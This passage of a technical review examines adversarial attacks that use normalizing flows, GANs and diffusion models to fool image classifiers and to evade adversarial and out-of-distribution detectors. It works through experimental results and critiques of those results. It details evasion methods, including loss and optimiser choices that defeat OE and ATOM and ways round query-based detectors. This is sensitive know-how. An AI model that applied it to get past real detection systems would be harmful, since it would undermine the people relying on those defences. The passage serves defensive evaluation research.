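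The lemma holds, but the conclusion about dependence needs more support. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *AdvFlow* (2020), asked in the published reviews whether the shifts the search learns are small enough for the Taylor approximation. Mixing the coordinates also doesn't guarantee dependence, because a rotation mixes them but leaves $\mathcal J\mathcal J^\top$ diagonal and the changes independent. A trained flow is unlikely to be a pure rotation, so this gap matters less in practice.

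A bigger limitation is that the result describes random variation around the shift $\mu$, but AdvFlow's final image comes from the centre of the distribution, without that variation. The search builds $\mu$ from the classifier's outputs, which can link the changes to different pixels in NATTACK too, for example if the classifier is sensitive to a whole edge. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether AdvFlow's changes are harder to detect.

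### The detection experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested LID, the Mahalanobis detector and Res-Flow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The classifier was a 34-layer ResNet. Res-Flow is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that uses a flow to model the classifier's features, because the features of a class may not follow a normal distribution. Res-Flow was designed for out-of-distribution detection, so they adapted it to detect adversarial images.

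All three detectors pass their scores to a logistic regression, which was trained on 10% of the images, with the other 90% used for evaluation. The images came from the test sets and were clean, slightly noisy or adversarial. The regression had to separate the adversarial images from the other two kinds, so detecting that an image had been changed wasn't enough.

The detectors had the advantage of training on adversarial images from AdvFlow, the attack under test, although the classifier's features stayed the same. Lee and colleagues' tests across attacks showed that this advantage can be large. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019), LID trained on FGSM images of CIFAR-10 scored 89.3% on FGSM but no more than 68.3% on three other perturbation attacks.

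As a further comparison, Dolatabadi and colleagues ran AdvFlow with an untrained flow, which had the same structure but random weights:

| Data | Detector | AUROC, NATTACK | AUROC, untrained flow | AUROC, AdvFlow | Accuracy, NATTACK | Accuracy, untrained flow | Accuracy, AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.576 | 72.1% | 77.1% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.669 | 95.6% | 97.5% | 62.2% |
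| CIFAR-10 | Res-Flow | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.670 | 94.6% | 97.2% | 62.6% |
| SVHN | LID | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.611 | 55.6% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.647 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | Res-Flow | 0.697 | 0.749 | 0.647 | 64.5% | 68.4% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, AdvFlow was much harder to detect than NATTACK. Two detectors that were almost perfect against NATTACK had an AUROC of about 0.67 against AdvFlow, even though they were trained on AdvFlow images.

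The untrained flow gives the best evidence about the cause. Its layers also mix the coordinates, so its changes should generally be dependent too, yet the detectors caught it even more easily than NATTACK. So dependence alone doesn't hide an attack. Training the flow on clean images made its attacks harder to detect, though it is less clear how. The pixel limit caps the largest change but not the average one, so a trained flow might escape detection partly by making smaller changes on average.

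The effect was much weaker on SVHN. The detectors already did poorly against NATTACK there, and AdvFlow lowered the AUROC by only 0.085 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.050 for Res-Flow. LID detected AdvFlow slightly better than NATTACK.

LID's results are weak evidence for the flow, since LID already performed close to chance in tests by Athalye and colleagues. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group privately that they hadn't intended LID as a defence.

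Every detector did better than chance, which shows that the AdvFlow images differ in distribution from the mixture of clean and noisy ones. By the limit given earlier, an AUROC of 0.670 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.19 between the two. If the accuracy figures give equal weight to attacks and other images, an accuracy of 62.6% means that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about 25 percentage points. A detector with that accuracy might, for example, catch 60% of the attacks while flagging 35% of everything else, which is far too many false alarms for practical use.

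AdvFlow never consults the detector, so an adaptive version of the attack might do better still.

### How similar the images are to clean data

Dolatabadi and colleagues use the change-of-variables formula to argue that AdvFlow's images are "distributed similar to the clean data", because the flow stays fixed and only the distribution of the codes changes. One NeurIPS reviewer found it unclear how changing the distribution of the codes affects the distribution of images.

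There is an exact answer for images before clipping. An invertible function matches every set of codes with one set of images, so it leaves the total variation distance unchanged:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(f(Z),f(Z')\big)=\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z')$$

Two sets of images are therefore exactly as far apart as their codes. This is a bound only if the distance between the codes is known, and a change that looks small in each coordinate can produce a large distance. If clean codes are standard normal and an attacker adds the same shift $\mu$ to all of them, the distance is

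$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{2}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.01 in each of 3,072 coordinates has a length of 0.55 and gives a distance of 0.22. A shift of 0.1 has a length of 5.5 and gives 0.99, so a detector that knew the shift could recognise almost every attack.

AdvFlow finds a different shift for each photograph, which makes detection harder. As the earlier example of latent norms showed, independent random shifts of about 0.1 are hard to detect from one code. Shifts of the same typical size can therefore be detected almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on how they vary between photographs. We can't tell which case applies just from the flow being fixed.

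The paper also plots how far each attack moves the codes, and AdvFlow's codes stay distinctly closer to the clean ones than NATTACK's. The plot gives no average distance or AUROC. It also measures distance in the same flow that AdvFlow searched, which favors AdvFlow because its search starts at the clean code and looks nearby. A defender's own flow might give a different result. Neither the code comparison nor any of the three detectors scores an image by its density under a model of images, as PixelDefend does, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a test would catch AdvFlow.

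In an earlier workshop paper, *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020), the same three researchers claimed that their perturbations "lie on the image manifold". *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) likewise treats a search over a flow's codes as a search for on-manifold errors. But an invertible flow has a code for every possible grid of colour values, including television static and any image altered by FGSM, so being an output of the flow doesn't show that an image is on the manifold. It would be informative for a GAN, whose outputs occupy only a thin part of pixel space, but with a flow only the probability of the code can distinguish a typical image from static.

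*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) tested attacks on synthetic pictures of curves, for which the manifold is known. Confining the search to that manifold made the attacks over 90% less effective. AdvFlow fooled an ordinary classifier on 99.4% of photographs, which would be surprising if it found only typical images. The comparison is loose, because the classifier of curves was trained on a very large number of accurately labelled images.

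Clipping makes AdvFlow less like sampling from the flow. The clipped image usually has a different code from the one the search chose, and clipping can disturb the structure that the flow gave to the change. The result is always a real photograph with each colour value changed by at most 8/255, so most of the image stays natural however poor the flow is. Since AdvFlow only edits photographs, the experiment can't show how detectors would handle images synthesised from scratch.

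On ImageNet, AdvFlow is even closer to a perturbation attack. It shrinks the photograph, changes the small copy using a flow for images of 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarges the change and adds it to the original. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that these images also come from the same distribution as the data, but they tested detection only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Flows trained on other images

An attacker may not have the classifier's training data. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore trained one flow on 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and another on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different classes. They then attacked CIFAR-10 test images, keeping the 9,000 images used for training out of the evaluation in the first case:

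| Classifier | Flow trained on CIFAR-10 training images | On 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images | On CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Free adversarial training | 41.2% | 40.2% | 40.0% |
| Fast adversarial training | 40.2% | 40.9% | 38.8% |
| Training with rotations | 40.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% |

The last three classifiers were trained on perturbed images using different methods. The success rates barely depend on the flow's training data, although the CIFAR-100 flow needed an average of 1,198 queries against the ordinary classifier, compared with 950.

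These figures measure success against classifiers, not detectors, and a higher success rate does not necessarily mean that the images resemble clean data more closely. On ImageNet, the untrained flow fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 classifier 97.8% of the time, and the trained one 87.5%. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the lower success rate as a tradeoff for giving the changes a structure like that of the data. The CIFAR-100 flow's perturbations still roughly followed the shapes in the photographs, which is encouraging for the attacker, but only a detection test could show whether they also evade detectors.

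### Later tests of AdvFlow

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AFLOW*, repeated the detection test with the same three detectors and a 34-layer ResNet. Their own attack, AFLOW, also changes a photograph's code in a flow, but it optimises the code directly with a gradient method. These are the AUROCs:

| Data | Detector | FGSM | BIM | AdvFlow | AFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.596 | 0.521 |
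| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.669 | 0.584 |
| CIFAR-10 | Res-Flow | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.656 | 0.633 |
| SVHN | LID | 0.979 | 0.906 | 0.626 | 0.621 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.648 | 0.654 |
| SVHN | Res-Flow | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.657 | 0.650 |

A second team reproduced the low AUROCs, with all six AdvFlow figures within 0.02 of the original ones. The replication used published code for the attack and the detectors, so it doesn't extend the result to other kinds of detector. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC and accuracy for BIM are identical to the Mahalanobis detector's for FGSM, which suggests a copying error in the FGSM or BIM column.

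Liu and colleagues also found that AdvFlow's success depends heavily on the pixel limit. On ImageNet photographs, with a 152-layer ResNet as the target, it succeeded 77.4% of the time when each colour value could change by four levels, but only 17.8% when it could change by one. AFLOW still succeeded 87.0% of the time at one level. A defender can't impose such a limit on an attacker, but the result shows that AdvFlow needs larger changes to succeed often, and larger changes are generally easier to detect.

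*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists AdvFlow with a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and an average of 841 queries, compared with 82 queries for CG-Attack, another flow-based attack.

Some later attacks start from the opposite premise, that adversarial images have their own distribution, which a generative model can learn. *DTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains a flow on images from existing white-box attacks, so that it can turn a clean photograph into an adversarial one with very few queries. *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does the same with a diffusion model. If these models learn their training distribution well, a detector trained on those white-box attacks may catch their output too. How hard a generative attack is to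 detect therefore depends partly on what its model was trained on.

Defenders still assume that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, an assumption AdvFlow was meant to challenge. *FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous flow, which moves an image gradually along a path, and flags the image if its initial velocity is high, on the reasoning that an image off the manifold has further to go. Its detection results are preliminary, and its two main versions are trained on images made with the PGD and C&W attacks.

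### Detecting the search instead of the image

AdvFlow's final image may be hard to detect, but the search submits hundreds of similar images first. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes recording queries and flagging a sequence that contains many near-copies. AdvFlow clips every query to within 8/255 of the same photograph, so two queries about it can differ by at most 16/255 in any colour value.

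Blacklight, a detector of this kind, stores a set of compact fingerprints for each query. In one test in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023), on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Blacklight caught every attack by NES, the search method that AdvFlow is based on. It took 8.6 queries on average to detect the attack, which needed 264. AdvFlow submits 20 images before it first moves the centre of its search, so Blacklight might catch it before then. However, the test covered NES on pixels, and changes made through a flow could affect the fingerprints differently.

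*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that innocent sequences, such as stills from a security camera, can look suspicious to query detectors, and that some attacks are known to bypass Blacklight. An attacker can also run the search on a different classifier and submit only the final image, which then has to fool a classifier it wasn't made for. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that AdvFlow's images do this more readily when the target was trained on perturbed images than when it is an ordinary classifier.

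## GAN images of the wrong subject against out-of-distribution detectors

AdvFlow's images stay within a few brightness levels of a real photograph. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, instead searched a GAN trained on faces for a portrait that a classifier of animals and vehicles would label, for example, "airplane". Every label such a classifier can give a portrait is wrong, and the portrait is adversarial if someone chose it to get a particular one. Kotuliak and colleagues similarly passed off company logos as traffic signs, but Hu and Pang also attacked out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag pictures of unfamiliar subjects.

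### The search

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that the classifier gives to image $x$, one for each class. The attacker takes a reference photograph $x_{\text{ref}}$ from the target class, such as a real airplane, and looks for the latent code

$$z'=\arg\min_z\;\ell\big(F(G(z)),\,F(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

If the loss $\ell$ is the squared difference, the search is for a face that produces the same scores as the airplane, whereas cross-entropy only raises the probability of "airplane". This objective has no term to keep the code near a random one, unlike those of Song and colleagues and of Kotuliak and colleagues. The experiments didn't measure how natural the faces looked.

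An attacker with full access to the classifier follows its gradient for up to 5,000 steps. An attacker who can only query the classifier makes up to 25,000 queries using Powell's method, which adjusts the code along one direction at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs. Both attackers see the scores for all classes, which a real service might not reveal.

Hu and Pang trained a WideResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and another of each on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They attacked these four networks with images from two StyleGANs, one trained on 70,000 photographs of human faces and the other on cartoon faces. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. They made ten attempts per class, so each result is based on 100 attempts for CIFAR-10 and 430 for GTSRB.

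Without a detector, attacks with full access succeeded in at least 97% of attempts. Attacks with query access succeeded in 83% to 97% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 92% on GTSRB. Attacks also succeeded without the GAN. When Hu and Pang used PGD to change real photographs of faces by at most 8/255 per colour value, the WideResNets gave the chosen label 100% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 99.3% for GTSRB.

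### ODIN, Outlier Exposure and ATOM

All three detectors compute their scores from the classifier's outputs. Hu and Pang set each threshold so that 95% of clean images passed.

ODIN needs no retraining of the classifier. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, convert the classifier's raw scores $f_1,\dots,f_N$ into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature $T$:

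$$S_i(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

ODIN flags the image if the largest of these probabilities is too low. Hu and Pang used $T=1000$. At such a high temperature, the approximation $e^u\approx1+u$ gives

$$\max_i S_i\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average raw score. ODIN therefore measures how far the highest score stands above the average. With ten classes, a gap of 12 gives 0.1012 and a gap of 5 gives 0.1005. The numbers are close, but the detector needs only their order.

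ODIN can also shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability, which tends to rise more for clean images than for unfamiliar ones. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues reduced the share of unfamiliar photographs that passed the detector from 34.7% to 4.3% on one collection. Hu and Pang tuned the size of the shift on ImageNet photographs and set it to zero for both WideResNets.

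Outlier Exposure (OE) retrains the classifier with a second collection of images, the outliers, that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big]$$

where $f_c$ is now the probability of class $c$ and $k$ the number of classes. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability, $1/k$, for every class. A picture of a mailbox should then get about 10% for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while a clean photograph of a cat gets nearly 100% for "cat". The detector flags images whose largest probability is low. OE raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.893 to 0.978.

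*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as its score. It selects which outliers to train on, because most are too easy to teach the network much. In each round for CIFAR-10, it draws 400,000 outliers, ranks them by the current score, skips the 50,000 that seem most like clean data and trains on the next 100,000. It uses PGD to perturb half of each training batch, so that the network learns to recognise outliers that an attacker has altered.

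Chen and colleagues tested both methods on six collections of outlier images, again with 5% of clean images flagged. OE missed 3.66% of unmodified outliers but 99.94% of those altered by a pixel attack. ATOM missed 1.69% and 20.55%, respectively.

The newest of the three detectors dates from 2020, and Hu had described the attack by 2023 in a doctoral dissertation, *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, so the results are little evidence of how more recent detectors would perform. Many of those lack tests of this kind. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues note in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) that most studies of detectors added to a finished classifier have neglected adversarial images.

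### Success against the detectors

An attempt now succeeded only if the image passed the detector and also received the chosen label. Each range covers both networks and both face generators:

| Data | Detector | Unmodified outliers that passed | Success, full access | Success, query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 46–55% | 86–96% | 40–59% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 0.11–0.23% | 13–56% | 35–75% |
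| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 0.014–0.038% | 56–86% | 11–34% |
| GTSRB | ODIN | 8.5–11.4% | 69–94% | 10–37% |
| GTSRB | OE | 0.002–0.014% | 23–73% | 1.2–7.4% |
| GTSRB | ATOM | 0.016–0.096% | 55–63% | 0.2–2.6% |

The high success rates against ODIN on CIFAR-10 mean little, because about half of the unmodified outliers also passed it. OE stopped nearly all of those outliers, so its failures are more informative.

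An attacker who can try many images has a chance even at a very low pass rate, though. OE with the WideResNet passed 0.11% of unmodified outliers on CIFAR-10. If these were spread evenly over the ten classes, about one outlier in 9,000 would pass as an airplane. An attacker who submitted 25,000 random outliers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that did. With the same number of queries, the search succeeded in 35% of attempts with human faces and 63% with cartoons. These results therefore don't establish that the search works better than submitting random outliers.

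The full-access results on traffic signs are much better evidence. By the same calculation, trying 5,000 random outliers would get one past OE as a chosen sign about 0.2% of the time on the WideResNet. The search succeeded in 73% of attempts with human faces and 42% with cartoons. It also did clearly better than chance against ATOM on CIFAR-10, succeeding in 86% and 56% of attempts, compared with about 7% for 5,000 random outliers.

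These comparisons assume that random faces pass as often as the unmodified outliers did. Hu and Pang don't name the collection the outliers came from, but every pass rate is a multiple of 0.002%, which fits a test on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set. They had used ImageNet to train OE and ATOM, so these two detectors may have rejected the outliers more easily than they would reject faces. Chen and colleagues measured a pass rate of 3.66% for OE on other collections, more than ten times Hu and Pang's figure. Counting how many randomly generated faces pass each detector would have shown whether the assumption holds.

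The attack also worked when Hu and Pang repeated it with a GAN trained on photographs of churches instead of faces. They chose these photographs because earlier evaluations of the detectors had used the same collection. With full access, the attack on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet succeeded in 81% of attempts against ODIN, 27% against OE and 50% against ATOM. With query access, the rates were 44%, 62% and 35%.

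Hu and Pang also stress that some classes remain easy to imitate even when the average success rate is low. When the attacker had query access and used human faces, the attack on OE with the CIFAR-10 WideResNet succeeded in all ten attempts for one class and in none for another. An attacker who is free to choose the class would choose the first. But their claim that the defences hardly reduce the success rate for the weakest class doesn't hold for traffic signs, where the attack on ATOM with query access succeeded at most three times in ten for any of the 43 signs. Even that maximum is probably partly due to chance, because it is the highest of 43 results from only ten attempts each.

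### Why the full-access figures are not upper limits

Against OE on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, cartoon faces succeeded in 13% of attempts with full access and 63% with query access. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of reversal as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. It also means that 13% can't be the best an attacker with full access could do.

The choice of loss and optimiser made a large difference as well. These are the full-access success rates for human faces on the same type of network:

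| Loss and optimiser | ODIN | OE | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference, plain gradient descent | 91% | 55% | 93% |
| Squared difference, plain gradient descent | 96% | 27% | 86% |
| Cross-entropy, plain gradient descent | 75% | 37% | 16% |
| Squared difference, Adam | 99% | 49% | 99% |

Adam adjusts the size of each step to the recent gradients. Changing only the optimiser raised success against OE from 27% to 49%. Success against ATOM rose from 16% to 93% when only the loss was changed, so testing ATOM with cross-entropy alone would have made it look far safer than it was.

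OE's training may explain why plain gradient descent did poorly. It teaches the network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on outliers, so a small change to a face may barely affect the outputs, which would make the gradient tiny. Adam compensates for small gradients, and Powell's method doesn't use gradients. This explanation fits the results, but Hu and Pang didn't test it. OE's lower rates don't show that it is more robust than ATOM, since a better search might close the gap.

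### Why images so far from clean data can pass

The total variation distance between portraits and CIFAR-10 photographs must be close to 1, because a person can tell almost all of them apart at a glance. A nearly perfect detector is therefore possible. The attack succeeds because these detectors reduce an image of 3,072 colour values to about ten outputs, and two very different images can have the same outputs.

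Suppose that a detector's score is some function $s$ of the classifier's outputs. If the search succeeds completely, then

$$F(G(z'))=F(x_{\text{ref}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\big(F(G(z'))\big)=s\big(F(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The face gets the same score as the photograph of the airplane, so it passes whenever that photograph does, and 95% of clean photographs pass. Making the face look more like an airplane would not help it pass. This holds for OE, ATOM and the version of ODIN without the pixel shift. With the shift, ODIN's score also depends on how the outputs change around the image, so two images with equal outputs can get different scores. Hu and Pang used a small shift for the DenseNets, and attacks with full access still succeeded in 86% to 93% of attempts on CIFAR-10.

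The same weakness had appeared with pixel attacks. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) attributed the failure of ODIN and of a classifier with calibrated confidence to the fact that both rely on unfamiliar images receiving low confidence, and an attacker can raise that confidence. In one setting, ODIN missed 97.4% of perturbed ImageNet photographs.

A score based on hidden features instead of outputs doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can optimise that score. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, had already searched GANs for images that pass detectors trained on CIFAR-10. Their search minimised the detector's own score, with no target class and no access to gradients. They sampled latent codes with probability

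$$p(z)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{f(G(z))}{T}\right)$$

where $f$ is the detector's score, higher meaning more suspicious, and $T$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low scores. Each search took 2,000 random steps and kept the least suspicious image. Yoon and colleagues compared the results with a query-based pixel attack limited to 0.01 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the AUROCs for house numbers and celebrity portraits:

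| Detector | House numbers, unmodified | Pixel attack | GAN search | Portraits, unmodified | Pixel attack | GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.593 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.771 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.463 | 0.484 |

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distances between features, did far worse than guessing against both GANs. CSI, which combines several scores in a feature space learned without labels, performed well on generated house numbers but not on generated portraits.

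The effect of using a generator is clearest with ATOM. Small pixel changes barely affected it because it had trained on them, but the GAN search lowered its AUROC to 0.616 and 0.771. Simple edits also reduced detection without a generator. When Yoon and colleagues rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared real photos of house numbers to find the least suspicious version, OE's AUROC fell to 0.751 and ATOM's to 0.908.

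Their data also support the concern about lucky draws. ATOM gave the least suspicious unmodified portrait a lower score than about 2,500 of 10,000 clean photographs, so that portrait would pass at a false positive rate of 5%. The best portrait from the GAN search scored lower than about 8,800 of the photographs.

Images that fooled one detector often failed to fool another of a different design. For example, OE and CSI each caught the images that had fooled the other. A defender could therefore run both, which would help until an attacker used both detectors' scores to search for images.

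### Training on generated outliers

As a remedy, Hu and Pang suggest a detector that focuses on the classifier's most vulnerable classes, perhaps by training it on GAN images, but they leave its development to future work. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the idea, which would involve retraining OE or ATOM on generated images and repeating the search.

Related experiments give mixed evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN images with real photographs as training outliers. On CIFAR-10, training with GAN images raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to only 0.896, while fine-tuning that network with real photographs raised it to 0.972. But they tested on other kinds of outlier, not on the GAN images that the remedy is meant to catch. They also found that a network trained on noisy images as outliers soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than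 before. A network trained on one GAN's images might likewise learn that GAN's flaws, and an attacker could switch to another GAN.

Later studies combined generated outliers with training on perturbed images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that almost all earlier defences did worse than guessing under PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and proposed a detector that uses a generator to make training outliers. *RODEO* (2025) also trains on generated outliers and reports an AUROC of 0.702 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Without training on perturbed images, its AUROC under attack fell to zero. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) alters synthetic outliers during training so that the network rates them as less likely to be outliers, and reports better robustness on out-of-distribution images.

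The PGD results concern changes to pixels, and ATOM's results show that robustness to such changes can be a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who searches a generator for images that fool the detector. The attacker can also search again after the detector is retrained, and Dunn and colleagues' generator kept fooling a classifier through many rounds of retraining.

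## A 2025 benchmark of detectors against GAN and diffusion attacks

Hu and Pang's portraits didn't belong to any of the classes used by the classifiers they fooled. More often, attackers use generative models to alter a photograph of something the classifier can recognize, so that a dog still looks like a dog but the classifier labels it a goose. *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2025, tests detectors on five attacks of this kind and proposes a new detector, Perturbation Forgery.

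The researchers write that these attacks "circumvent all current adversarial detection methods", but their results don't support a claim that broad. One earlier detector, EPS-AD, fails badly against four of the five attacks, while another, SPAD, loses less than 0.1 of AUROC. They tested two other detectors, LID and LiBRe, only on attacks that use no generative model. All five attacks start from a photograph, so the benchmark has no images synthesised from scratch.

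### Networks that output a perturbation

Three of the attacks, CDA, TTP and M3D, use generated perturbations, so they need no search for each photograph.

For CDA, the benchmark used a published network trained on ImageNet against a 152-layer ResNet. This attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. TTP tries to make the classifier give a chosen label. The benchmark used eight target labels, including grey owl, French bulldog and fire engine, with 125 images for each. M3D, whose full name refers to minimising the maximum discrepancy between models, has the same eight targets. Its network trains against classifiers where their outputs differ most, so that its perturbations also work on classifiers not used in its training.

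According to Wang, Li and colleagues, these networks mostly change the main subject and fine detail, and change smooth backgrounds little. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the fur would change more than the sky. PGD spreads its changes more evenly than the networks do. CDA's noise covers more of the picture than the other two networks' noise.

### Diff-PGD

In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), Xue, Araujo and colleagues combine PGD with a diffusion model in an attack called Diff-PGD. They argue that PGD pushes an image away from the distribution of real photographs, which makes its changes easy to remove. They therefore designed Diff-PGD to make changes that survive an attempt to clean the image.

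The cleaning method is SDEdit, which adds some noise to a photograph and lets a diffusion model remove it. After $K$ levels of noise, the photograph $x$ becomes

$$x_K=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_K}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is random normal noise and $\bar\alpha_K$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $K$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_K=0.99$, for example, the result is 99.5% of the original brightness plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The diffusion model then works back through the same $K$ levels. With a small $K$ the picture keeps its content and loses faint patterns, whereas a large $K$ redraws more of it.

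Ordinary PGD increases the classifier's loss on the image itself. Diff-PGD increases the loss on the cleaned image:

$$x_0^t=\mathrm{SDEdit}(x^t,K),\qquad x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}\Big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t}\,\ell\big(f(x_0^t),y\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps of the attack, $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell$ is the loss for the true label $y$, and $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps every colour value within a fixed distance of its value in the photograph. Changes that the diffusion model would remove don't help this attack, so the search tends to find changes that the model would keep as part of the picture.

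After $n$ steps, either of two images can serve as the attack. The image $x^n$ stays within the pixel limit but is somewhat noisy. Its cleaned version, $x_0^n$, looks more natural but can exceed the limit because it isn't clipped after cleaning.

Xue and colleagues attacked a 50-layer ResNet on 250 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack had a high success rate after more than five steps. A faster version, which doesn't follow the gradient through the diffusion model, took about five seconds per image instead of ten and succeeded 99.6% of the time after ten steps. At a limit of 8/255, it succeeded 98.8% of the time.

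They also tested whether the images survive purification by a diffusion model. These are the attack's success rates after purification, with all images made to fool the ResNet-50:

| Classifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, $x^n$ | Diff-PGD, cleaned image $x_0^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
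| WideResNet-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

The purifier was also SDEdit, with five denoising steps instead of the attack's two. The test therefore shows that Diff-PGD's changes survive a slightly stronger version of the process they were optimised to survive. Heavier noise may still remove them. *Beyond Classification* (2025), a study of purification for general-purpose image models, found that purifying with a lot of noise consistently disrupted perturbations, even when the attack had included diffusion. Attacks that included a little noise kept some of their effect against defences that also added a little noise.

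Xue and colleagues use "stealthiness" to mean whether people notice the change. In a small survey, 87 people accepted Diff-PGD's images as realistic more often than PGD's. They did not test a statistical detector, so their claim that the images stay close to the distribution of real photographs was not tested against detectors until the benchmark.

The fifth attack, Diff-Attack, also edits a photograph through a diffusion model but does not limit individual colour values. It is the same attack as DiffAttack, whose images were mostly recognised as modified by participants in the study by Fazlija and colleagues. The benchmark used 20 denoising steps and 30 rounds of optimisation for this attack.

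### LiBRe, SPAD and EPS-AD

The benchmark compares Perturbation Forgery with four earlier detectors of adversarial images. Only LID, which estimates the dimension of an image's neighbourhood, had the advantage of training on every attack it was tested on.

LiBRe turns part of a trained classifier into a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It treats an image as suspicious if plausible versions of the network give different results for it. This resembles the uncertainty score of Feinman and colleagues, who switched off random parts of a network.

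SPAD was originally designed to detect adversarial faces. It adds hand-designed noise to clean photographs and trains a network to tell the altered copies from the originals. Five of its developers also worked on Perturbation Forgery, which extends this idea.

EPS-AD uses a diffusion model to estimate the gradient of the log-density of clean images, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which points from an image towards regions where clean images are more common. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the gradient is $-(x-m)/v$, so it points back to the mean and grows longer as $x$ moves away. A short gradient therefore suggests a typical image. Diffusion models learn such gradients in training because removing noise from an image requires moving it towards clean images.

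The gradient at a single noise level is a weak test, so EPS-AD averages over many. The *expected perturbation score* of an image is

$$\mathrm{EPS}(x)=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of clean images after the diffusion process has added noise up to level $t$. The literature calls the gradient a "score", hence the name, but it is a long list of numbers and not yet a detection score.

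To get a single number, EPS-AD compares the list with those of clean images by the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $s$ be the EPS of the suspect image and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ those of $n$ clean ones. With a batch of one suspect image, and the average taken over all pairs, the squared MMD is

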